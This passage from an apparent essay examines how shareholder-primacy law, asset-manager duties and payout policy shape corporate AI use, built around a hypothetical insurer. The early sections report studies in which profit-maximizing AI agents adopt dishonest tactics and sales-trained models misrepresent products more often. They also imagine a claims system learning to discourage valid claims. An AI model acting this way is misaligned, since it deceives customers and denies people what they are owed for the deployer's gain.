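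Simulated shops show that an agent told to maximize money can find dishonest ways to do so without anyone suggesting them. They are much weaker evidence about real companies, because the simulated customers can't sue or warn their friends, no regulator investigates price-fixing, and no manager reads the agent's emails. Few real companies would give a system both such an open-ended goal and control of the whole business. The insurer's system, for example, can decide claims but can't set premiums or negotiate with competitors, so it has fewer ways to cheat, although it makes 600,000 decisions a year.

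Researchers would learn more from the simulations if they varied the instruction. An agent could run the same shop under orders to maximize its balance, to maximize it within the law, or to serve customers well while covering its costs. The differences in refunds and prices would show how much of the behavior came from the goal.

### Training a system on sales

A company can also train a goal into a system without writing it down as an instruction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when success is measured by whether customers buy.

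El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who chose the pitch they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' explanations. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check each pitch against the product's description.

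| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original model | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, with explanations | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, with explanations | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

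The increases are small in absolute terms. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's summary was from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, though a company that sends a million pitches would still send about 3,200 more misleading ones. The summary pairs that rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

The results for Qwen also raise doubt about the paper's central idea that models gain sales at the expense of honesty. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, but its pitches sold hardly any better. The extra falsehoods may therefore be partly a side effect of the training rather than what persuaded customers. El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts. Harmful content also rose in nearly every case, but disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

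The insurer could have the same problem if it trained its system on past claims and rewarded low costs. A request for one more document might lead some customers to drop their claims, and training would then favor such requests. The system could learn to make them even if no manager had thought of the tactic and its written instructions were to be fair.

### How much of the company's goal reaches the system

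A bounded AI service carries out a specific instruction much more fully than a general aim. The models tested by Köbis and colleagues followed nearly every plain request to lie about a die roll. In So's experiment with a fictional manufacturer, an instruction to maximize profit made models dismiss ambiguous warnings only 6.8 percentage points more often. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and models.

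In much business use, a profit goal can have little effect on how an AI system works. A system that corrects a software error does much the same thing for a charity as for a listed company. Shareholder primacy may influence which software gets built, but that happens before anyone writes the system's instructions. The goal matters more when the system's decisions move money between the company and someone else, as they do in claims, pricing, billing and sales. Sales outreach was among the fastest-growing uses in Anthropic's data for February 2026.

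In those uses, the system may also do things that no director wanted, because the measure left something out or training rewarded bad behavior. Regular reports on wrongly refused claims could reveal many of these problems and would also help protect the directors from a lawsuit over failed oversight. But this remedy works only if the board objects to what it finds. If the board wanted to pay as little as it could get away with, software would probably carry out that policy more reliably than 400 claims handlers, some of whom would refuse.

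## What asset managers owe their clients, and how that bears on companies

The hypothetical insurer's directors answer to its shareholders, but most of those shareholders probably invest other people's money. When Milton Friedman wrote his 1970 essay, households owned about 80 percent of the shares in American listed companies. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales report that households by then owned 27 percent, while institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned 60 percent.

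Many institutions use an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money and usually votes the shares it holds for them. The largest, including BlackRock and Vanguard, mainly run index funds, which buy shares in nearly every large company rather than picking among them. Asset managers owe fiduciary duties to their clients, separate from the duties directors owe a company. One of the insurer's claims handlers may own a small part of the insurer through her pension. The pension's manager owes her a duty as a saver, but that duty doesn't extend to protecting her job if AI might replace her.

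### Prudence and loyalty in American law

American courts once tended to judge a trustee's investments one at a time, so a trustee who bought a risky share could be liable for the loss even if the trust as a whole did well. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, courts judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. This prudent investor rule requires trustees to match the portfolio's risk to the trust's needs and, normally, to spread the trust's money across many investments. They must also invest solely in the beneficiaries' interest. According to the official commentary, social investing breaches this duty if it sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests to a cause.

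The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, imposes similar duties on those who run private employers' pension plans. It covers 401(k) plans, in which employees choose among funds that their employer has selected. Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026), in *Spence v. American Airlines*, set out its two main tests:

- **Prudence.** A fiduciary must use the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use.
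- **Loyalty.** A fiduciary must act solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's costs.

The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that "benefits" in ERISA means financial benefits, such as retirement income. A pension manager therefore can't sell the insurer's shares merely because it dismissed 400 people, but she can if she expects the dismissals to lead to badly handled claims that drive customers away. Hart and Zingales note that state pension funds and mutual funds tend to follow ERISA's rules even though the statute doesn't bind them.

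The same duties apply to voting. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, said in 1988 that deciding how to vote a plan's shares is a fiduciary act (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### English trust law

The leading English case, *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), arose from a dispute over the mineworkers' pension scheme. The coal board and the miners' union each appointed half of the scheme's trustees. The union's trustees, led by Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold the ones it had, and avoided energy companies that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that the best interests of a pension scheme's beneficiaries are normally their best financial interests, and that trustees must put aside their own political views.

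The same rule would apply to a trustee who wanted the insurer's pension scheme to avoid investing in AI suppliers to protect the claims handlers' jobs. Megarry allowed for a rare exception where all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral objections to, say, alcohol, because they might not benefit from earning more by investing in it. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, took a looser view in 2014, saying that pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and if doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

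Charities have more freedom because they exist for a purpose other than paying benefits. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental aims wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement. The High Court allowed this because the trustees had weighed the conflict with the charities' purposes against the likely financial cost. By the same reasoning, a charity that helps unemployed people might avoid companies that replace staff with AI.

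### The portfolio problem

Finance textbooks express a prudent investor's task as a formula, which builds on work that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The investor chooses a portfolio to

maximize w′μ − (λ/2) w′Σw

where:

- **w** lists the share of the money that goes into each investment, and w′ is the same list written as a row so that it can multiply the others.
- **μ** lists the expected return on each investment.
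- **Σ** is a table showing how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together.
- **λ** measures how much the client dislikes risk.

The first term, w′μ, is the portfolio's expected return. The second subtracts a penalty for risk based on w′Σw, the variance of the portfolio's return. The result is one way to measure risk-adjusted return, the expected return after allowing for the risk taken to earn it.

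Suppose two shares move independently, and each has an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, which makes the variance of each 0.04. If λ is 3, putting all the money into one share scores 0.08 − 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Splitting it equally keeps the expected return at 8 percent but halves the variance to 0.02, so the score rises to 0.08 − 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. The law tells trustees to diversify because doing so can lower risk without lowering the expected return.

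The formula has no term for claims handlers or customers, so effects on them count only if they change μ or Σ. If the insurer's AI system refuses valid claims and customers leave, the expected return falls. If the refusals might bring a large lawsuit, the risk rises. But if few customers realize that the insurer owed them money, the refusals raise its expected return, and the formula gives its shares more weight in the portfolio.

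A client who cared about such harm could count it against an investment and accept a lower return. ERISA doesn't let a pension manager make that trade-off on the client's behalf.

The formula also treats the companies' returns as given. That is reasonable for an investor who can only buy and sell shares. But a manager who votes 5 or 10 percent of a company's stock may be able to change what the company does and so affect the returns of other companies in the portfolio.

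### Spence v. American Airlines

A federal court in Texas has gone furthest in policing how asset managers use their votes. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines over its 401(k) plans. He objected that BlackRock, which managed money for the plans, used its votes and influence to pursue environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims rather than financial returns alone. Lipton explains that BlackRock's policy at the time was to encourage companies to prepare for a move away from fossil fuels.

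In January 2025, after a four-day trial, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that American had acted prudently because other large plans did much the same. He complained, though, that the industry's "powerful repeat players" had rigged that standard. He still found American disloyal because it let its own corporate interests influence how it ran the plans and did not question BlackRock's ESG activity, which it knew about.

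In its final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded no damages because Spence had not shown that the plans lost money. But it permanently barred American from allowing any voting on the plans' behalf for non-financial ends that aren't in members' best financial interest. It also ordered American to add two independent members to its benefits committee, and required the committee to certify each year that its managers vote only to maximize members' long-term financial returns.

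O'Connor refused to reconsider in February 2026 and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million in fees. Martin and colleagues expect the fees to encourage similar suits, but they say no other court has ruled on the substance of the question. The court's reasoning also has a weak point, because if BlackRock's votes caused the plans no measurable loss, it is hard to tell whether the votes sacrificed members' returns or were a reasonable attempt to protect them from a financial risk.

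An employer choosing a manager for its 401(k) plan may still conclude that a manager who never supports social proposals is safer. The order would not stop a manager from voting for a proposal that asks an insurer to report on its AI errors, if the manager could show that the errors threaten returns. But the manager would have to write down that justification and perhaps defend it in court, while a vote against the proposal would attract little attention.

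### The Labor Department's changing rule

The Labor Department's view of ESG depends on who is president. In December 2020, under Donald Trump, it issued a rule that required plans to monitor and keep records of how their managers voted their shares. The Biden administration announced in March 2021 that it would not enforce that rule, and replaced it in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights*. The 2022 rule let plans consider the economic effects of climate change and use ESG factors as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal investments, as Weinberg (2026) explains in *News & Commentary*.

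The second Trump administration stopped defending the 2022 rule in court in May 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Labor Department drops defense of ESG rule* (2025). In April 2026 the Labor Department told plans to vote their shares "for the exclusive purpose of maximizing risk-adjusted return," as quoted in PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL's Alternate ESG Rule*. The House had narrowly passed a bill in January to write a similar standard into ERISA, but the Senate has not acted on it.

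On November 23, 2026, the Department proposed a rule that would remove the tiebreaker and a provision that lets plans consider their members' preferences when choosing funds (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). Officials expect that plans would rarely choose ESG funds under the rule. The proposal is not yet final, so the 2022 rule still applies.

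The shareholder group As You Sow, which campaigns on environmental and social issues, objected to the proposed rule in a statement, *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026). As the title suggests, even supporters of ESG argue in terms of workers' savings, because that is the legally relevant argument under ERISA.

### When one company's gain costs the rest of a portfolio

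A duty to maximize clients' returns could still give an asset manager reason to restrain a company that harms other companies, because a diversified client also owns shares in those companies. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on others and does not appear in the company's own profit.

Suppose a company releases an AI tool that happens to make fraud easier. The tool adds $100 million to the company's value and takes $150 million from the value of banks and retailers. A fund that owns 1 percent of each of these businesses gains $1 million and loses $1.5 million, for a net loss of $500,000. The company's directors see a gain of $100 million. If the fraud also costs ordinary people $80 million, neither the fund's result nor the company's includes that loss.

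The fund's interests can differ from the public's in other ways, as two more invented cases show.

| AI deployment | Company's value | Other listed companies' value | People outside the market | Fund owning 1 percent of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that makes fraud easier | +$100 million | −$150 million | −$80 million | −$0.5 million |
| Cheaper service that takes customers from rivals | +$100 million | −$150 million | +$200 million, through lower prices | −$0.5 million |
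| Replacing staff who then earn less elsewhere | +$100 million | No change | −$120 million | +$1 million |

The fund has the same financial reason to oppose the cheaper service as it has to oppose the fraud tool, although the service makes society as a whole $150 million better off. It also has reason to welcome the staff cuts, even though workers lose more than the company gains. In practice, dismissed workers would spend less at other listed companies, which might reduce the fund's gains, but it would have a financial reason to object only if it lost more than $1 million elsewhere. If AI reduced wages across the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the lost spending could be large enough to matter to index funds.

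### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to establish that directors have a duty to consider the interests of diversified investors. Delaware directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders. McRitchie argued that sensible stockholders diversify, and that institutions, many of which must diversify by law, held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares. These investors' wealth depends mostly on the whole economy rather than on Meta. He concluded that Meta's directors had to consider what was good for the economy and could not harm the economy to raise Meta's profit.

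His complaint relied on press reports about internal Meta documents. According to those reports, the company knew that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that a change to Facebook's algorithm had made the platform "an angrier place." Meta cited $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 it spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg owned about $67.6 billion in Meta shares, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000, so they gained from decisions that helped Meta at the expense of other companies. If a court had agreed, the directors would have lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that their whole business model was fair.

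Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in April 2024, holding that directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company. He wrote that no Delaware court had said so explicitly because the point was too basic, but he found it implied in older cases, including *Revlon*. Many of the noteholders whom Revlon's board tried to protect were probably stockholders too, yet the board could not favor the notes over the share price. If directors may not consider stockholders' other investments in the same company, they can hardly owe a duty to protect stockholders' investments in other companies.

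Laster took the problem of externalities seriously but thought company law was a poor tool for solving it. Delaware is a small state, and companies that disliked a duty to diversified investors could incorporate elsewhere. He thought regulation should be the main remedy, with company law supporting it by treating directors as disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit. He also noted that founders who agree with McRitchie can write a duty to diversified investors into their company's charter, and he drafted sample clauses for them.

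His answer is convincing as law, since a trial judge could not overturn the Delaware Supreme Court. As policy, it depends on governments to regulate harm in time, a weakness it shares with Hansmann and Kraakman's defense of shareholder primacy.

### What boards may consider

Directors who want to limit harm to others can usually do so. Laster himself wrote that a board's duty to one company's stockholders does not prevent it from considering society. He argued that a company that consistently harms the wider economy may become a pariah, which is bad for its long-term value. The board of the company with the fraud tool could therefore withdraw the tool to protect the company's reputation.

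The law professor Jeffrey Gordon goes further in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He agrees that a court can't force a board to serve diversified investors, but he thinks the business judgment rule lets a board choose to. He argues that boards already do so in other matters. Many adopt standard governance rules that index funds prefer, even when the directors think different rules would suit their company better. Boards also take more risks than an undiversified owner would like, because diversified shareholders can offset a failure at one company with a success at another.

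Gordon's examples show that diversified investors influence boards, but most of the examples concern changes that can also raise the company's own share price. Withdrawing a profitable AI tool solely to protect other companies' shareholders would be harder to defend after the craigslist decision.

### Whether index funds should press companies

Gordon has also argued that index funds should use their votes to reduce risks to the whole market, a policy he calls systematic stewardship. An index fund can't escape such risks by selling, because it has to hold the index. The policy fits a duty to maximize clients' risk-adjusted return, since a fund would accept a lower return from one company only if the whole portfolio benefits. Even the Labor Department's 2026 guidance on voting, read literally, seems to allow that.

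But funds have little financial reason to make the effort, as Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst pointed out in 2019. The fund in the fraud example could save its investors $0.5 million by persuading the company to withdraw its tool. At an annual fee of 0.05 percent, the manager would earn an extra $250 a year, which wouldn't pay for one meeting. A manager with many such funds would earn more, but it would need to estimate how a single AI product affects thousands of companies.

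A fund that did press companies might not help the public. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose work Laster cites, describe a "dark side" to managing companies for diversified investors. Investors who own several competing companies gain if those companies all produce less and charge more, so the fund in the table has reason to oppose the cheaper service. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a study that found airline tickets cost 3 to 7 percent more than they would have if airlines had no shareholders in common. Later researchers attributed the pattern to changes in the airlines' market shares instead, and economists still disagree about the effect.

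Pressing companies also carries legal risk. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that the managers' climate goals amounted to a conspiracy to reduce coal production. A judge let most of the claims proceed in August 2025, and Vanguard has since settled, according to Lipton. If the same managers asked every large insurer to slow its use of AI, they might face a similar accusation.

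In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, added another deterrent. They said that an investor that owns more than 5 percent of a company and ties its votes for directors to specific demands may have to file the form for investors who seek to influence control. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the change.

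### Shareholder welfare and market value

Hart and Zingales accept that companies should serve their shareholders but object to the focus on money, because shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than wealth. Someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution may want the companies she owns to make similar choices. They therefore argue that companies should maximize shareholders' *welfare*, which includes their ethical concerns, rather than the market value of their shares.

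Friedman's answer was that a company should make as much money as it can, and shareholders can then spend the money on whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separate from the business, such as a gift to charity. But some harm is inseparable from the way a company makes its profit, and shareholders can't cheaply undo it afterwards. In the insurer's case, the shareholders could give part of their dividends to the dismissed handlers, though this would be hard to organize. They could hardly find and repay every customer whose valid claim the AI system had refused.

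In their model, each person gives some weight to harm she feels responsible for. A shareholder might choose between a clean policy that earns $100 and a dirty one that earns $150 but does $60 of damage. The dirty policy earns $50 more, so she votes for the clean one if she counts each dollar of damage as a loss of more than about 83 cents ($50/60).

The same test applies to the insurer. Option A (AI settles claims) saves $18 million a year more than Option B (handlers keep their jobs). Suppose Option A costs the 400 handlers $24 million a year in lost income and distress. A shareholder would vote for Option B if she counted each dollar of their loss as more than 75 cents. Few people may care that much about strangers' losses. If the system also refused valid claims, raising the total harm to $60 million, the threshold would fall to 30 cents.

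### Amoral drift

Companies may choose the dirty policy even if most of their shareholders would vote against it. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and use takeovers to explain it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it turns dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million for all the shares and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell at a price that values the company at $110 million.

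Each small shareholder reasons that her decision won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold early. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she received. So everyone sells, the company turns dirty, and the bidder makes $30 million. The reverse doesn't happen, because anyone who paid $150 million for a dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50 million.

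Hart and Zingales acknowledge that this kind of bid is now rare. Delaware law makes it hard to threaten holdouts with a lower price, and poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. Activist investors also need other shareholders' votes, and asset managers cast many of them. The drift can still happen if these managers believe their duty is to maximize financial value, because they may then support an activist whose plan most of their clients would reject.

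Their remedy is to ask shareholders directly. Companies could hold votes on broad policy questions, such as whether to sell high-capacity gun magazines, and asset managers could poll their clients or offer funds that promise to vote a certain way. BlackRock and Vanguard now let some investors choose among several voting policies. The Labor Department's proposal, by contrast, would stop 401(k) plans from considering members' preferences when choosing funds.

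### Replies to Hart and Zingales

Kahan and Rock doubt that people who can't agree on a policy as citizens will agree on it as shareholders. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' values differ enough, maximizing market value could be the best workable compromise, but they deny that it is neutral. They argued in 2022 that a company that pollutes harms shareholders who object, just as one that gives up profit to reduce pollution harms those who want only money.

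Shareholder votes are also distributed by wealth, since people with more shares get more votes, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. A claims handler with a small pension would have almost no say over Option A, however much it harmed her, so a vote would reflect her interests only as far as richer people cared about them. Shareholder welfare is therefore a broader goal than market value but a much narrower one than the welfare of everyone a company affects.

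In a simple version of their 2017 model, fierce competition makes shareholders more willing to reject a harmful method, because the method earns them little extra profit. But their paper also covers a company whose one rival has already adopted the method. If the insurer kept its handlers and lost its customers to a fully automated rival, its shareholders would have given up profit without protecting many jobs.

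Hart and Zingales cite recent votes as evidence that shareholders care about more than money. In 2021, for example, 81 percent of the votes at the chemicals company DuPont supported a proposal that the company report on its plastic pollution. This is fairly weak evidence, since a shareholder interested only in profit might also want to know about a risk of lawsuits. Lipton suggests that large asset managers supported such proposals partly because they thought most of society did. The political backlash showed that opinion was more divided than they had assumed.

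### Votes on AI

American shareholders can put questions about AI to a vote under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include certain shareholder proposals on the ballot for their annual meeting. Anyone who has held $25,000 of stock for a year can submit a proposal, and smaller holders must hold theirs longer. Most proposals only make a request, so the board can ignore one even if a majority votes for it. A company may leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business" unless the proposal raises a significant question of public policy.

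The AFL-CIO, a federation of American labor unions, used the rule to ask Apple for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Apple argued that it could exclude the proposal from the shareholder vote because it concerned ordinary business, but the SEC's staff disagreed. In February 2024 the proposal won 37.5 percent of the vote, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General. A similar proposal at Netflix won 43.3 percent that June. Both results were high for proposals that management opposed. The proposals asked for information rather than limits on how the companies used AI.

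The largest American asset managers have supported few environmental and social proposals. BlackRock backed fewer than 2 percent of them worldwide in the year to June 2025, and Vanguard backed none in the United States in 2024. They said that many proposals were too prescriptive or dealt with risks that companies already managed. In February 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected a conservative group's request for a report on how the company obtains data for AI. American funds must publish all their votes by the end of each August, so researchers can check whether managers treat AI differently from other social issues.

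On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff announced that for the proxy season running to September 2026 it would stop reviewing companies' reasons for excluding shareholder proposals, except the claim that a proposal was improper under state law. Companies still had to notify the SEC when they excluded a proposal. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff would reply, on request, that it had no objection, without checking the claim. A shareholder who disagreed had to persuade the company or sue it.

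Texas has also made it harder for shareholders to submit proposals. Lipton reports that a new law lets listed companies headquartered and incorporated there require anyone making a proposal to own $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes, and to seek support from holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power.

Suppose a union pension fund owned $25,000 of the insurer's stock and wanted to propose an annual report on valid claims that the insurer's AI system had refused. Under the old practice, the SEC's staff would have judged whether the insurer could exclude the proposal as ordinary business. In the 2026 season, the insurer could have excluded it without that review, and the fund would have had to decide whether to sue over a request the board could ignore. If the insurer moved to Texas and adopted the new threshold, the fund would need forty times as much stock to submit the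 proposal.

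## Whether profits from AI are reinvested or paid out

A company can benefit its shareholders by paying them cash, or by investing its profit and leaving them with shares in a larger business. The claim that directors' duties steer AI toward accumulation depends on companies investing the profit. But a duty to shareholders doesn't require a board to invest it, and the shareholders in *Dodge v. Ford* sued to get cash. A board that cares only about the value of the shares has to compare what the company could earn on the money with what shareholders could earn on it elsewhere.

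### When reinvestment makes shares more valuable

Finance textbooks make this comparison with the constant-growth formula:

*P = E(1 − b) ÷ (k − br)*

where:

- **P** is the value of all the company's shares today.
- **E** is its earnings, or profit, over the coming year.
- **b** is the share of earnings it retains and reinvests each year. It pays out the rest.
- **k** is the return investors require, which is what they could expect from other investments of similar risk.
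- **r** is the return the company earns on the money it reinvests.

In the first year the company pays out E(1 − b) and reinvests Eb. The reinvested money adds Eb × r to the next year's earnings, so earnings and payments to shareholders both grow at the rate br. Investors value later payments less, discounting them at a rate of k per year. The formula gives the total value of this endless series of payments, as long as br is smaller than k.

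Suppose a company earns $100 million and investors require 8 percent.

| What the company does | Return on reinvestment | First year's payout | Yearly growth | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything out | None | $100 million | 0% | $1,250 million |
| Retains half | 12% | $50 million | 6% | $2,500 million |
| Retains half | 8% | $50 million | 4% | $1,250 million |
| Retains half | 6% | $50 million | 3% | $1,000 million |

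The company in the last row grows every year, and from the 25th year it pays out more than the company that never grew. Its shares are still worth 20 percent less today because shareholders have to wait so long for the larger payouts. If investors require 8 percent, they would pay $1.50 for the 12 cents a year that a dollar reinvested at 12 percent earns. At 6 percent, the same dollar earns 6 cents a year, for which they would pay only 75 cents. Reinvesting therefore raises share value only while the company expects to earn more on the money than investors require.

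The same test applies to the $30 million a year that the hypothetical insurer saves under Option A, in which AI settles claims. The bidder in the earlier takeover example valued savings at ten times their annual amount, which implies a required return of 10 percent. If the insurer spent one year's $30 million on more automation that returned 12 percent, the investment would bring in $3.6 million a year and be worth $36 million. At a 6 percent return, it would be worth $18 million, and a board serving shareholders should pay a dividend instead.

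### Limits of the formula

The formula doesn't work if growth reaches the required return. A company that reinvested 70 percent of its earnings at a 12 percent return would grow by 8.4 percent a year, and the formula would give it a negative value. No company can grow that fast forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy. High returns usually last only until competitors copy whatever produced them.

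Real companies also run out of good projects. If the first $50 million earns 12 percent and the next $50 million earns 4 percent, the average return is a respectable 8 percent, even though shareholders would have been better off receiving the second $50 million in cash.

The required return can change too, since investors want a higher return from a riskier business. If a large bet on AI raised k from 8 to 10 percent, the company that retains half its earnings at 12 percent would be worth $1,250 million instead of $2,500 million. That is the same as if it had paid out all its earnings and k had stayed at 8 percent.

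The formula also assumes that a company can keep its current earnings without investing. Suppose competitors would take 4 percent of its earnings every year if it didn't invest. If it paid everything out, it would then be worth only $833 million, less than the $1,000 million in the table's last row. The 6 percent return in that row leaves out the losses the investment prevents. With those included, reinvesting $50 million makes next year's earnings $7 million higher than they would otherwise be, a return of 14 percent. Defensive spending can therefore be good for shareholders even if profit barely grows.

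A company can also invest more than it earns by borrowing or selling new shares. Nobody knows r in advance, and the estimates mostly come from managers, who may have their own reasons to want a larger company.

### Whether managers keep too much or pay out too much

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to keep too much cash. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company has funded every project that earns at least the required return. Shareholders would be better off receiving that cash, but managers of larger companies have more power and usually more pay, so they are tempted to spend it on growth. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry, which had plenty of cash after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring even where the expected returns were too low, and they bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil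 acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen recommended debt because a company can quietly cut its buybacks but has to pay its lenders.

In 2000, William Lazonick and Mary O'Sullivan made nearly the opposite complaint. They argued that large American companies had once reinvested their profits in equipment and employees' skills, but from the 1980s, under pressure to maximize shareholder value, increasingly cut staff and paid the money out to shareholders. Lazonick later calculated that 449 large listed companies spent 54 percent of their profits on buybacks and another 37 percent on dividends from 2003 to 2012. In his view, this deprives companies of the long-term investment that innovation needs and rewards shareholders, most of whom bought their shares from other investors and never put money into the business.

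Jensen welcomed payouts to shareholders. Lazonick and O'Sullivan regretted them but agreed that shareholder pressure increases them. Both accounts therefore count against the fifth link. If the insurer fits Lazonick and O'Sullivan's description, it will replace the handlers and spend the $30 million on buybacks. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no increase in investment under managers with business degrees.

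But money that leaves one company may be invested in another. The law professor Jesse Fried and the accounting scholar Charles Wang subtracted the large sums that American listed companies raised by issuing shares from what they paid out to shareholders. They found that the net payouts from 2007 to 2016 came to roughly 40 percent of profit, far less than the usual figures. A wealthy shareholder might use his part of the insurer's dividend to buy bonds from a company that builds data centers, and the insurer's saving would then pay for investment at that company.

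### AI spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The largest technology companies are now reinvesting more than either complaint would lead one to expect. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects their plans for capital spending, which covers data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

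| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Buybacks, January to September 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 | Do founders control the votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Negative | No |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | None | Negative | Yes |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Under $13.6 billion | Positive | No |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | None | Negative | Yes |

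The four plans total as much as $740 billion, though some of that will go to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The buyback figures come from a Reuters analysis of these four companies and the software company Oracle, described in 东方财富网's *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies paid out 9.3 percent of the cash their operations generated, down from 27.4 percent a year earlier and the lowest share in at least 15 years. Their buybacks fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, nearly all of which was Microsoft's, while their dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion.

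Microsoft and four other large technology companies cut payouts because of their spending on AI, not because their operations brought in less cash. 李 (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*, reports that their operations generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, 29 percent more than a year before. But capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding operating cash for the first time in records going back to 2011. Free cash flow fell from $143.5 billion to negative $14 billion.

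Some companies raised money from investors to cover the difference between their capital spending and what their operations brought in. From July to September, Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion and its operations brought in $42.4 billion. It issued $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet borrowed $29 billion and raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares. The year before, it had bought back tens of billions of dollars' worth of its shares.

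Meta went from large share buybacks to none within a year. It reports that in 2025 it generated $115.8 billion from its operations, put $72.2 billion into capital spending and spent $26.3 billion on buybacks, none of it in the last three months of the year. Meta (2026) reports that it bought back nothing in the first half of 2026, compared with $22.9 billion in the same period of 2025, and took on $24.9 billion of long-term debt. Its free cash flow from April to June was $784 million, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier.

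Meta also announced job cuts affecting about 8,000 employees in May 2026. The savings could cover only a small part of its investment. Even if each job cost $500,000 a year, the cuts would save $4 billion a year, or about 3 percent of Meta's planned capital spending.

These companies fit the fifth link almost perfectly, but they are unusual. Most of them build AI systems and rent out computing power, while the insurer only buys AI services. Companies in the rest of the American stock market are still paying shareholders. In July 2026 the index company MSCI found a shareholder yield, meaning payouts as a percentage of market value, of 0.28 percent in technology and communications and 1.99 percent elsewhere. Part of the gap exists because technology shares are expensive, and the same payout is a smaller percentage of a higher price.

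A company that pays out everything it saves by using AI can still contribute to accumulation, because its AI supplier may reinvest the fees. Suppose the insurer pays its supplier $10 million a year, saves $30 million after that cost, and distributes the full $30 million to its shareholders. The supplier may put its $10 million toward another data center.

### Whether duty, investors' beliefs or founders' control explains the spending

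Directors' duties to shareholders can't explain why the companies stopped buying back shares, because those duties hardly changed. Meta spent $44 billion on buybacks in 2021 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. The business judgment rule would have protected either choice.

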